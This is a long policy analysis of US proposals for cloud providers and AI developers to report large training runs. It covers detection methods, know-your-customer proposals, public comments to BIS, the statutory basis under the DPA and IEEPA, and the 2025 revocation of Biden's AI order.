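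The largest machines in these experiments had eight chips, while a reportable run would use tens of thousands. Detection may be easier at that scale, since Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 percent of their disguised training when it ran on several chips at once and the traffic between chips gave extra clues. Someone still has to test this on a large commercial cluster.

Some ordinary work also looks like training because it can repeat the same steps in a steady cycle. Kimpson and colleagues list computers dedicated to reading users' prompts and offline jobs that put a huge batch of questions to a finished model. A building where customers only fine-tune small models would also trigger the detector, and the meter cannot measure how large each run is.

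Mistaking training for inference may become more common. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at problems are inference, so a provider that counted only the weight updates could miss much of the run. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 percent figure does not cover this case, because their training recordings contain no reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge. Heim and colleagues accept that providers would have to keep updating their methods.

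### Proposals to make providers check

Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, the month Biden signed his order. They modeled it on the know-your-customer rules in banking. Any customer about to exceed a set number of computing operations would have to show who owned and ran it, describe in general terms what it wanted the computing for, and name anyone it was subletting to. The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer who had promised to run finished models but seemed to be training a new one. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government.

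The proposal would have covered far fewer customers than BIS's cloud rule, which required identity checks on every foreign account, however small. But it would also have applied to Americans, and its reporting threshold was lower. Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the computing used for models such as GPT-4, which they estimated took about $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time.

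One argument for checking Chinese customers instead of banning them is that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported one. A ban might also push Chinese companies to build their own capacity where the US could not see it.

Banking also offers warnings for cloud reporting. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers then began splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Fighting financial crime cost American institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, according to an industry estimate cited in the proposal.

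Heim and colleagues developed the idea in March 2024, while BIS was taking comments on its cloud rule. They wanted providers to verify what customers told them as well as keep records. If a customer said it was training several small models, for example, the provider would compare this with the chips' activity and ask questions if the two did not match. The provider could limit how much computing a customer could rent until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

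To protect privacy, they suggested that providers pass on information only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This approach fits the evidence on classification better than BIS's draft does. A provider that was unsure how to classify a customer's activity would ask the customer first, which could resolve most misunderstandings. However, the government would rely more heavily on providers' judgment about their own paying customers.

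### Customers the provider sees only in part

When a customer splits a training run across several providers, each provider sees only part of it. A run split across one company's data centers is fairly easy to spot because the company can combine its own records, but a run split between competitors is much harder to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers could look at how much data a customer's machines exchange with outside addresses, but says this would probably be difficult unless the providers share information. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, and asked the government for guidance on how to do so without breaking antitrust law.

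Heim and colleagues think the size of the models limits how easily developers can avoid reporting by splitting a training run across providers. They expect each new generation to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below a line set just above existing models. This is persuasive for a run of 10²⁷ operations, but a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ could be split between two providers without either reaching the line. Most of the first runs to cross a line will exceed it only slightly.

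Training across distant sites used to be slow because the chips had to exchange results constantly, but newer methods let them do so less often. The machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024 synchronized only once every 38 minutes. It is uncertain whether anyone has used such methods to avoid a reporting rule.

When customers buy computing through a reseller, the provider's bill names the reseller, and the total may combine hundreds of small customers or conceal one very large one. The provider can still tell from traffic between the machines that 20,000 of them are working on a single job, but it has to rely on the reseller to learn whose job it is. BIS's draft rule took this approach by requiring foreign resellers to report training runs to their American suppliers.

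Developers that train on their own chips, as Google does in its own data centers, have no cloud provider. Others have close financial ties to the companies that host them, as OpenAI did with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon when Heim and colleagues were writing. Heim and colleagues feared that such ties would give a provider a strong incentive to help its partner avoid scrutiny, and suggested inspections and protection for whistleblowers. BIS's other proposal would still have required an American company training on its own chips to report its largest runs, but neither proposal would have required this of a foreign company training on its own chips abroad.

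## What did companies and other commenters say?

The Commerce Department asked for public comments on both rules. Cloud providers argued, among other things, that they could not see what their customers did with rented chips. Most of the commenters discussed here accepted the aims of the proposals but argued about how much information the government needed and from whom.

### The 21 comments of 2021

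The first round of comments, in September 2021, covered only the identity checks and account restrictions in Trump's order. AI was added to the program two years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarized the 21 comments without naming the commenters when it proposed the cloud customer rule in January 2024.

Commenters disagreed about how broadly Commerce should define cloud infrastructure. Many wanted the broadest possible definition, to catch more attackers. Others feared that a broad definition would cover companies that sell only platforms for building applications, or finished software used over the internet. The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, favored a broad definition. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centers and domain registrars, the studios thought Commerce's definition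 extended even to online advertising and payment services. The coalition opposed this reading.

| What some commenters wanted in 2021 | What BIS proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Leave out American providers' foreign subsidiaries | Left them out |
| Let providers match their checks to the risk | Agreed |
| Avoid checking national identification numbers | Dropped the numbers |
| Define cloud infrastructure broadly | Kept the order's broad definition and added examples |
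| Help police get data from domain registrars | Left domain registration out |
| Exempt providers that follow good security practice | Allowed exemptions on application |
| Allow no exemptions | Refused |
| Borrow from existing sanctions procedures | Drew on the Treasury's |

BIS made concessions mainly on how providers would carry out the checks. It had no real answer to commenters who doubted the checks would work at all because skilled attackers know how to avoid them.

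### Would identity checks work, and at what price?

Industry groups raised that doubt again in 2024. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives, had concluded in September 2023 that the checks in Trump's order were unlikely to reduce foreign attackers' abuse of American servers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and ten other associations cited this finding in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024), which argued that attackers would not give their real details. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which also signed the letter, asked BIS in its own comment to withdraw the rule.

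The committee's members came from the industry that would have paid for the checks, so its view calls for some caution. But the committee assessed checks that included national identification numbers, which BIS later dropped, making its version easier to evade. BIS offered no evidence against the committee's view. CSET, the Georgetown research group, supported the checks as an important first step that could deter some attackers, while conceding that they would not stop every misuse.

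The objection is strongest for the hackers Trump's order targeted, who may need only one cheap server for a weekend and can pay with a stolen card. A company that rents tens of thousands of chips for three months has to negotiate a contract and pay very large bills, which is much harder to do under a false name. Identity checks therefore suit the AI part of the rule better, but that part did not require checking every foreign customer.

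The Coalition also criticized BIS's estimate that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each know-your-customer review. For a provider with 1,000 new accounts a year, the total would be $39,000 at BIS's figure and $500,000 at the banks' lowest figure. But the survey is a poor guide to cloud providers' costs, because it came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, and a bank's review covers much more than a name, an address and a payment method. Checking most cloud customers would probably have cost closer to BIS's figure.

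The Coalition had a better case on the number of companies affected. BIS based its high estimate on 1,812 telecommunications resellers. The Coalition pointed to the census category for hosting and data-processing companies, which had more than 17,000 entities. Some of those would not have been covered either, but a web host is much closer to the rule's definition than a company that resells telephone service.

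The Coalition argued that the rules would also affect American customers, because a provider can be sure who is foreign only by checking everyone. BIS had written that providers would collect basic data from everyone but verify only foreigners' identities. However, the draft regulation exempted an account from the other duties only if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. The objection is largely right, because a provider facing heavy fines would probably have asked many Americans for documents.

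The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a privacy group that supported the rule's aim, thought few documents could prove that a customer was a United States person. It argued that a passport or green card would be enough but a driver's license would not, because foreign visitors can get one. CDT overlooked that the rule's definition of a United States person included anyone located in the country, so a license with an American address would have been fair evidence. The harder problem for an online provider is that a customer in Moscow can route traffic through Massachusetts and claim to live there.

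CDT worried that providers would keep copies of these documents, exposing journalists, dissidents and others if someone stole them. It wanted providers to destroy the copies promptly after checking them. BIS might have agreed, since it had asked whether to require secure deletion for accounts that only Americans own and use. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, went further in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) and called the checks a threat to free speech online.

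Microsoft supported a narrower rule for checking customers. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company wanted BIS to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and keep the amount of data small. Friedman counted nearly 500 comments on the proposal, including one from BSA, a software industry group that wanted lower costs and a closer focus on foreign ownership, and one from Amazon Web Services, which raised security issues.

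### European privacy law

CDT said BIS's plan to make providers keep customer records for two years after an account closed conflicted with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. It also argued that the stored data would make cloud providers more attractive to the attackers the rule was meant to stop.

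BIS had heard concerns about the GDPR in 2021. It replied that its proposal was consistent with international obligations, "either because the specific information requested is not protected", or because exemptions applied. The first reason cannot be right for individual customers, since their names, home addresses and card numbers are personal data. BIS did not say which exemptions applied. The GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member state law. An American rule would not count, so providers would have needed another ground, such as a legitimate interest in obeying American law. It is unclear whether European regulators would have accepted that.

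BIS chose two years to give investigators time to ask for the records, and it also asked whether there were other ways to preserve access. CDT wanted a shorter period and less data. A shorter period for customers who rent very little might have met most of CDT's concerns, but neither side proposed one.

In their joint letter, the associations warned that foreign customers might believe American providers were collecting personal data to pass to the police. They feared this could strain the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, which lets European companies send personal data to certified American ones. The signatories included associations representing German industry and Japanese electronics companies, so the warning did not come only from American sellers.

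### Which services, and whose customers?

The commenters who had worried in 2021 about platforms and finished software still had reason to worry. BIS wrote that its definition covered "managed" services, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, and all services for which the customer does not control the underlying hardware and contracts with someone else for access. Read literally, the second category includes web-based email.

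The Coalition argued that the rule could cover a blog-hosting platform and everyone who wanted to start a blog on it. It also objected to BIS's examples. Customers of content delivery networks choose which files the network copies, but they do not run programs on it. If BIS's "proxy services" included virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's traffic, the rule would have required identity checks for a tool many people use for privacy. BIS had left out domain registrars, but they often also sell the address-translation service on its list.

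The test in the regulatory text is whether customers can run software that is "not predefined". That is narrower than these examples, and a court might have excluded most blogs and private networks on that ground. But a provider would have had to choose between the binding text and its regulator's explanation, at the risk of a fine. The Coalition's request for definitions of "software" and "predefined" was reasonable, and BIS could have met it in a few lines.

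The Coalition's complaints about resellers are weaker. It argued that companies at the bottom of a supply chain have no reason to hold payment details for customers they never meet, and that resellers guard their customer lists. But under BIS's draft, a supplier would not have needed the list, because its customer was the reseller, which checked its own customers. The exception was that a foreign reseller would have reported any customer training a large model to its American supplier, which might have competed for that customer.

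The Coalition also wrote, incorrectly, that the proposal did not define a reseller. BIS defined one as a person with a "Reseller Account", but did not specify when a company that combines rented servers with its own software stops being a reseller and becomes the seller of a different product. This needed clarifying because thousands of software companies run on rented servers.

The joint letter and the Coalition preferred the exemption for providers with a program to deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, was studying how providers might set up such programs, possibly through a consortium. It consulted people who had done customer checks in finance. But the Coalition thought getting the exemption might be harder than doing the checks. A provider would have had to treat suspicious identity papers as a warning sign, which assumes it collects them. BIS also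 set no deadline for deciding on applications.

### Would foreign customers leave?

CDT, the Coalition, the joint letter and CSET all warned that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States. They were right that BIS had not weighed this risk, because its cost estimate left out lost business. BIS did promise to consider competitive harm before cutting off a country or a person, but that would not have helped a provider whose customers left because of the ordinary checks.

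CSET, CDT and the joint letter gave no figures for how many customers would leave. Some could have avoided the rule without changing companies, because it did not cover an American provider's foreign subsidiary unless the subsidiary resold its parent's capacity. That would have reduced the loss to American firms, but it also gave attackers and AI developers an easy way around the checks. CSET wanted BIS to persuade allied governments to adopt similar rules, the only remedy the commenters offered for both the lost business and the evasion.

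### The reports on AI training

CSET wanted BIS to go ahead with the identity checks but delay the AI reporting rules until allies had matching ones. It worried that allied governments would object to Washington receiving information about their companies' models. It also said BIS had not explained why it wanted to monitor the training of models when the harm comes from their use. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, a model anyone could download from Meta, in cyberattacks without having to train anything.

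The eleven associations also wanted Commerce to split the rule in two and limit the AI reports to "countries of concern". BIS could have split the rule, but it could hardly have agreed to the limit, because Biden's order called for a report whenever any foreign person, regardless of country, trained a covered model. The associations and CDT also argued that the reports conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law that restricts what some providers may tell the government.

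The Coalition wrote that providers "have no way of knowing" when a customer is training any AI model. But in October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, said in a comment on the other rule that data centers were well placed to notice jumps in use that might indicate large training runs. The evidence on chip-hours and power draw supports the Institute's view for very large customers.

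The associations were right, though, that providers do not normally know a customer's training or cybersecurity practices. The Coalition proposed letting providers rely on a signed statement from the customer, and BIS should have accepted this for information that only the customer has. A provider with good reason to think the statement was false would still have known enough to be liable.

### How often should developers report?

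Three business groups commented on the developer and cluster rule on 11 October 2024, the last day for comments, and all wanted fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one a year. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) would have accepted one or two. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) made the same request and also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions.

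All three thought BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year for each company was far too low, though none offered a figure of its own. The Chamber said the work would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. Split evenly among those five groups, BIS's estimate comes to about 17 hours a quarter each, which does seem too low. But even ten times the estimate would be less than the work of two full-time employees, and these companies spend $70 million or more on the chips for one training run. SIIA's concern for start-ups seems unconvincing for the same reason.

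Annual reporting would also have left a large gap, because each notice covered only the next six months. A company that reported every 15 April and decided in May to train a model from November to January would not have had to mention the run until after it ended. Under BIS's schedule, the run would have appeared in the July notice. Two notices a year, in April and October, would have given BIS about two weeks' warning. The associations did not propose that companies report less often but further ahead.

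Safety groups thought quarterly reports were too slow for some events. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from Encode Justice, a youth movement concerned with AI, strongly supported the rule and called it "narrow, non-burdensome." But it cited a press report that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model before release, and that the team later judged the model unsafe. With quarterly reports, BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions in the two weeks before a release and around the start or end of a large run. This would have helped BIS see test results before a release, which the draft did not ensure. BIS would also have needed to know the release date, though, and the draft required notice only of plans to train a model or acquire a cluster.

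The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) asked that companies report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week of finding them. It defined these as abilities that one would not reasonably expect from the company's planned activities. This duty would have been hard to enforce, because companies would have judged for themselves what they had expected. The *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked that BIS have the power to request extra reports after rapid breakthroughs, which would have been simpler.

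The Chamber and SIIA also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA wanted to let such a company just confirm that nothing had changed. BIS had described nearly the same approach in its preamble but left it out of the regulatory text, so the request would have been easy to grant.

### What BIS should ask

SIIA wanted fewer questions, limited to what national security required. It also wanted companies to be able to answer some of them at greater length, in their own words.

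SIIA's examples also suggest what BIS asked in its unpublished survey of January 2024. SIIA wrote that the survey collected scores on standard tests of general performance, which it called imperfect and open to gaming. It wanted BIS to focus less on a "pause" in development and more on whether a company had the right safeguards. It also wanted questions that reflected the real role of outside evaluators, who advise companies but do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. BIS had probably asked when a company would stop training or withhold a model, and what outsiders had said about the model. Both are reasonable questions for a government, though BIS would have learned little from yes-or-no answers.

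The Future of Life Institute wanted much more detail about the red-team tests because averages can mislead. In its example, 100 biologists test whether a model helps them make a biological weapon, and on average it makes them 10 percent more effective. Ten of them might have gained 20 percent and ten others nothing, and the best results matter most for a weapon. The Institute therefore asked for raw data, results that companies had discarded as flukes, and anonymous profiles of the testers that gave their expertise and any financial ties to the developer.

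BIS's draft asked for "the results" of testing, so a company could have reported only an average. The testers' profiles would have been easy to provide and useful, since a test by amateurs can make an unsafe model look safe. Requiring raw data is harder to justify, because transcripts of a model helping with a weapon are dangerous in themselves and SIIA had asked BIS to collect as little as possible. The Institute sensibly suggested that companies unable to share the data report the range and distribution of the results instead.

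The Institute also wanted the first report to include an overview of all existing models and security measures, which would have covered clusters that companies had finished before the rule took effect. It asked BIS to register large collections of chips and to require identity checks on American cloud customers, whom the cloud rule was written to exclude. Both the Institute and IAPS wanted a way for employees to report to BIS directly. BIS had not proposed one, and would have depended on what each company chose to disclose.

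### Keeping the reports safe

SIIA considered it unsafe for companies to email their notices to BIS. It pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email does not help if an intruder can read the inbox. It recommended an isolated system with strict access controls, and a secure website like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses to collect statements from software suppliers. In April, CSET had suggested a web portal for the cloud rule. The text of the proposal supports SIIA's objection, and BIS would presumably have changed the method.

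The three business groups also wanted BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. BIS had already promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, and FOIA allows agencies to withhold information that another law protects. An explicit exemption would have added little legal protection, but BIS could have written one to reassure companies.

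IAPS asked BIS to set criteria for passing on safety and security information, and suggested that the agency might become a clearing house that sorted reports and shared them. If one developer discovered a way that model weights could be stolen, for example, the others would benefit from knowing. Sharing within the government would have been fairly easy under BIS's plan, but giving a company's information to its rivals or to outside researchers would probably have needed either the company's consent or a finding by the president that withholding it harmed national defense. BIS would therefore have had to rely on summaries that did not identify the company.

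### Universities and open models

The rule covered universities, but hardly any could have afforded a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Their laboratories were much more likely to cross the order's lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological data, which BIS had left to a separate survey. Encode Justice criticized the word "primarily" because it could exempt a model trained on more biological data than a covered model if the exempt model was also trained on enough other data. BIS would have had to settle this before sending out the survey.

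In Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation objected to computing thresholds partly because they could burden open-source projects and hinder innovation. The threshold was too high for this to be a problem in 2024. Even Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest downloadable models, was well below it by Epoch AI's estimate.

The draft also fit open developers badly because BIS asked who possesses a model's weights and how the company protects them. A developer that has published the weights has no good answer to either question, and the one about protection would have made sense only before release. BIS could instead have asked open developers what tests they ran before publishing, since they cannot take a model back afterward.

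## Did the law support the rules, and what did the 2025 revocation end?

The Commerce Department's authority to require these reports depended on two statutes, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 for developers and cluster owners and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 for cloud providers. Most commenters argued about how much the department should ask for rather than whether it had this authority. Commerce had a good case under both laws for most of what it proposed. Its weakest claim was that the DPA, a law about defense supplies, let it question AI developers about the safety of their models. No court seems to have ruled on its authority under either law before Trump revoked Biden's order.

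### From supply surveys to safety questions

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president demand reports, records and sworn testimony from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. This power includes collecting information to study whether American industry can support the national defense. President Barack Obama delegated it to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and Commerce passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Anyone who willfully ignores a demand faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, much less than the maximum under the cloud customer rule.

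In the Federal Register, BIS cited a passage in the DPA that links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support national defense. It used the passage to argue that military suppliers would need advanced AI models and that the government might have to stimulate the development of those models. Title III of the DPA lets the president do so through loans, purchases and subsidies. This matters legally because it connects the reports to a power the government might use.

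The connection is close for some of the questions. BIS could hardly decide whether to subsidize AI developers without knowing how many there were. The security of model weights is also a fair subject, because a supplier serves the military poorly if an enemy can steal or sabotage its product.

The questions about dangerous abilities are harder to defend. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the DPA's original wartime powers included requisitioning property, setting prices and wages, and settling labor disputes, but Congress let these expire in 1953. The surviving parts let the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', finance production, and organize cooperation with industry. None of them lets officials set safety standards for products or stop a company from making one. If BIS can demand only information that helps it administer these powers, it is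 not obvious why it needs to know whether a model can copy itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that foreign adversaries might misuse such a model, and that the government might then have to invest in countermeasures. That link is real but indirect, and by the same reasoning BIS could question any manufacturer about any product that an enemy might use against the United States. BIS also gave its critics some support by mentioning "stringent standards for safety and reliability" in its press release, since section 705 gives it no such standards to enforce.

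BIS did not use a more direct argument available in the DPA's definition of national defense. It quoted the sentence that covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", but left out the next one, which adds critical infrastructure protection and emergency preparedness. Another statute defines emergency preparedness to include preparing for hazards to the civilian population. A biological weapon or an attack on the power grid fits those words much better than it fits "military production". Morrison Foerster's lawyers quoted both sentences but left open whether the definition was wide enough for the AI reports.

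Presidents of both parties have interpreted the Defense Production Act (DPA) broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy, used "under an ever-expanding definition of national defense". Biden used the act to support clean energy technology, and Trump declared in April 2026 that natural gas processing and storage were essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). But both uses involved financial help for producers, so they are weak precedents for making companies that seek nothing from the government answer questions every quarter.

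BIS usually uses this power for industry surveys. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations, according to an official release on Newsroom America. The survey is entirely about supply and covers the costs and delays holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) among defense suppliers.

In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. If the developer and cluster rule had been challenged after that, BIS would have had to persuade a court that its interpretation of "national defense" was the best one, not merely a reasonable one. The words "in his discretion" would have helped BIS, because the Court left room for statutes that expressly give officials a choice. A court would probably have upheld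 the January 2024 survey and the quarterly notices, but it might have either upheld or struck down the demand for red-team results.

### A statute that keeps expiring

Congress has always given the DPA an expiry date and renewed it more than 50 times. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few permanent sections, but section 705, which contains the power to demand reports, is not among them. That power therefore lapses whenever Congress misses a renewal deadline, as it did in the fall of 2025.

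| Date | What happened to the DPA |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the act expires |
| November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extends it again, to 11 December 2026 |

The last extension is part of a stopgap budget law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the law extended. The December date for the DPA comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the bill.

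The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill, would extend the law to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would also expand the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events, which might make it easier to justify questions about AI and biological weapons.

If the developer and cluster rule had been in force, companies would have owed BIS a notice on 15 October 2025, when section 705 had lapsed. A company could have argued that BIS had no power to demand the notice.

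### Reports under a national emergency

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) takes effect when the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. He can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, and he can require any person to keep records of such transactions and report on them, including before they take place. The cloud customer rule similarly required American providers to identify foreign customers and report their training runs, including planned ones.

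Biden followed the statute's wording closely in his letter to Congress, where he called the cloud provisions "record-keeping and reporting requirements". He justified extending an emergency about hackers to AI by citing "developments in associated technologies" and the possibility that attackers could use large models that foreigners train on American cloud services.

A legal challenge would have started with the loose link between these models and hacking. Congress allowed the president to use IEEPA's powers only against the threat he has declared, and they "may not be exercised for any other purpose". But the rule's definition of a model useful to attackers covered most large language models. For example, a company in Lyon that rented American chips to train a model for translating contracts would have been reported to Commerce under a power meant for dealing with attackers.

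The government could have replied that nobody knows which models will help attackers until after they are trained, and that requiring a report is about the mildest step IEEPA allows. Judges rarely second-guess a president's view of a foreign threat, so this argument would probably have succeeded. It would have been stronger if BIS had limited the reports to particular countries. Eleven trade associations had asked for that limit, but for other reasons.

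IEEPA also bars the president from regulating, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials", such as films, publications and news. In 2020, two federal district courts relied on this exception when they blocked Commerce's restrictions on the video app TikTok, which included a ban on internet hosting services for the app. Foreign customers of American cloud providers also publish a great deal, so a provider might have used the exception against the rule's special measures, which could cut off a whole country's customers. The exception would have been a weak defense against a duty to report a training run, because reporting doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

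The main court decision on IEEPA since Biden's order is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held on 20 February 2026 that the statute does not let the president impose tariffs. According to *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the vote was 6–3, and the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA grants, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

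The Supreme Court's tariff ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for the cloud reports. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme court strikes down tariffs* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's observation that IEEPA "contains no reference to tariffs or duties", but the statute does refer to records and reports. However, Roberts also noted that no earlier president had interpreted the statute as Trump did, which could help someone challenging the identity checks. The Treasury has long used IEEPA to require banks to keep records and report blocked property, but before Trump's 2021 order nobody had used it to make an entire industry check the identity of every foreign customer. BIS would have had to argue that the checks were a larger version of an old practice.

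### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda on subjects from immigration to climate. In it, he accused the previous administration of inflationary, illegal and radical practices, but gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

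The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order because, it claimed, the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI development. On 23 January 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which likewise described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. He ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

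The complaint about ideology has little to do with section 4.2. Its reports would have covered chips, security measures and tests for dangerous abilities, and it set no rules on what opinions a model should express. The complaint about burdens is more serious, but few developers would have had to report, and they could easily afford the paperwork. The expensive part of the program was the identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which came from Trump's own 2021 order.

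In its 2024 comment, the youth group Encode Justice had rejected the claim that the rules were burdensome. A second reply is that the government may miss some models if developers can choose whether to share information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point without taking sides, in analyzing the voluntary review of new models that Trump set up in June 2026. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines the covered models too narrowly. It also lists possible benefits for companies that join, including closer cooperation with defense agencies on security.

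According to the analysis, the government's attention has also shifted from making AI safe to protecting it from threats such as cyberattacks. On that view, Trump's administration was still interested in what developers know about their models, but it stopped compelling them to share it and narrowed its interest mostly to cybersecurity.

### What is left

| Part of the program | Legal basis | After 20 January 2025 |
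|---|---|---|
| January 2024 survey | DPA | Already answered; no continuing duty; no public account of what happened to the data |
| Developer and cluster rule (RIN 0694-AJ55) | DPA | Never final; no withdrawal notice found |
| Cloud customer rule (RIN 0694-AJ35) | IEEPA | Never final; formal withdrawal unconfirmed |
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | IEEPA | Not among the orders revoked that day |

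Companies had answered the survey once and BIS had not required updates, so there was nothing to cancel. BIS probably still has the answers, because revoking the order did not oblige it to delete them and federal agencies normally have to keep records until an approved schedule allows them to be destroyed. The promise to keep the answers confidential rests on the DPA, so the revocation did not affect it. BIS does not appear to have published any findings.

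The formal status of the two proposals is less clear. A search for the developer and cluster rule's identifier, RIN 0694-AJ55, turns up no withdrawal notice, and whether BIS withdrew the cloud customer rule is unconfirmed. Both can be checked in the Unified Agenda, the twice-yearly list of rules that federal agencies are working on, where each rule keeps its number. An entry there would show whether BIS still plans to act. Neither an entry nor the lack of a withdrawal notice makes a proposal binding, and an agency can leave a proposal untouched for years.

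In theory, BIS could still finalize either proposal. Doing so without asking for comments again would be unwise, because the technology has changed a lot since 2024 and the order that was the reason for most of the drafts' AI provisions has been revoked. A company that objected could argue in court that it never had a fair chance to comment on the rule under the new circumstances.

The cloud customer rule rested on two presidential orders, so the 2025 revocation removed only part of its basis. The reports on AI training came from Biden's order, while the identity checks, the exemption for providers with good security practices and the special measures came from Executive Order 13984. The revocation, Executive Order 14148, targeted Biden's actions and did not revoke Executive Order 13984. In June 2025, Trump amended the 2015 order that declared the underlying emergency instead of ending the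 emergency. Executive Order 13984 therefore seems to remain in force, though this should be checked against any later orders.

If the order is still in force, Commerce is still instructed to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers. Providers have no duty under the order until a rule is final, and outsiders generally cannot sue to make an agency carry out an executive order.

### Why it could end in a day

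Revoking an executive order does not repeal a final rule. The agency normally has to publish a second rule, give reasons and, in most cases, take comments. Companies have to comply in the meantime unless the agency chooses not to enforce the rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, took effect a week before Biden left office. The new administration soon announced it would not enforce the new requirements, but the rule stayed in the regulations until BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

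BIS had nothing comparable for section 4.2. Comments on the cloud customer rule closed 266 days before the inauguration, and comments on the developer and cluster rule closed 101 days before it, but BIS finished neither rule. On 20 January Trump also told agencies to issue no new rules until his appointees had reviewed them, which would have stopped both proposals even if Biden's order had stayed in force. A last-minute final rule might not have lasted either, because Congress can void recent rules by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act. In 2025 it used that power against more than a dozen rules from Biden's last year.

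No statute required the reports. The Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act let a president collect such information but do not require it, and Congress had not passed a reporting law for AI developers or cloud providers. When Trump withdrew the instruction, Commerce had no other duty to continue.

BIS kept its power to require survey responses after Biden's order was revoked, because that power comes from Obama's separate 2012 delegation. The bureau still relies on the DPA for its industry surveys. While section 705 remains in force, BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new executive order or rule, much as it did in January 2024.

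## Who must report or get a license for large amounts of computing power today?

As of early December 2026, the duties to report or get a license fall on chip suppliers and data center operators, not on foreign companies that rent American chips. These duties depend on where the chips are and who uses them. Outside the United States, suppliers and operators need a license once companies from China and other restricted countries can use more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. No such limit applies inside the United States. A provider there does not have to report even a very large training run, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finished its cloud customer rule.

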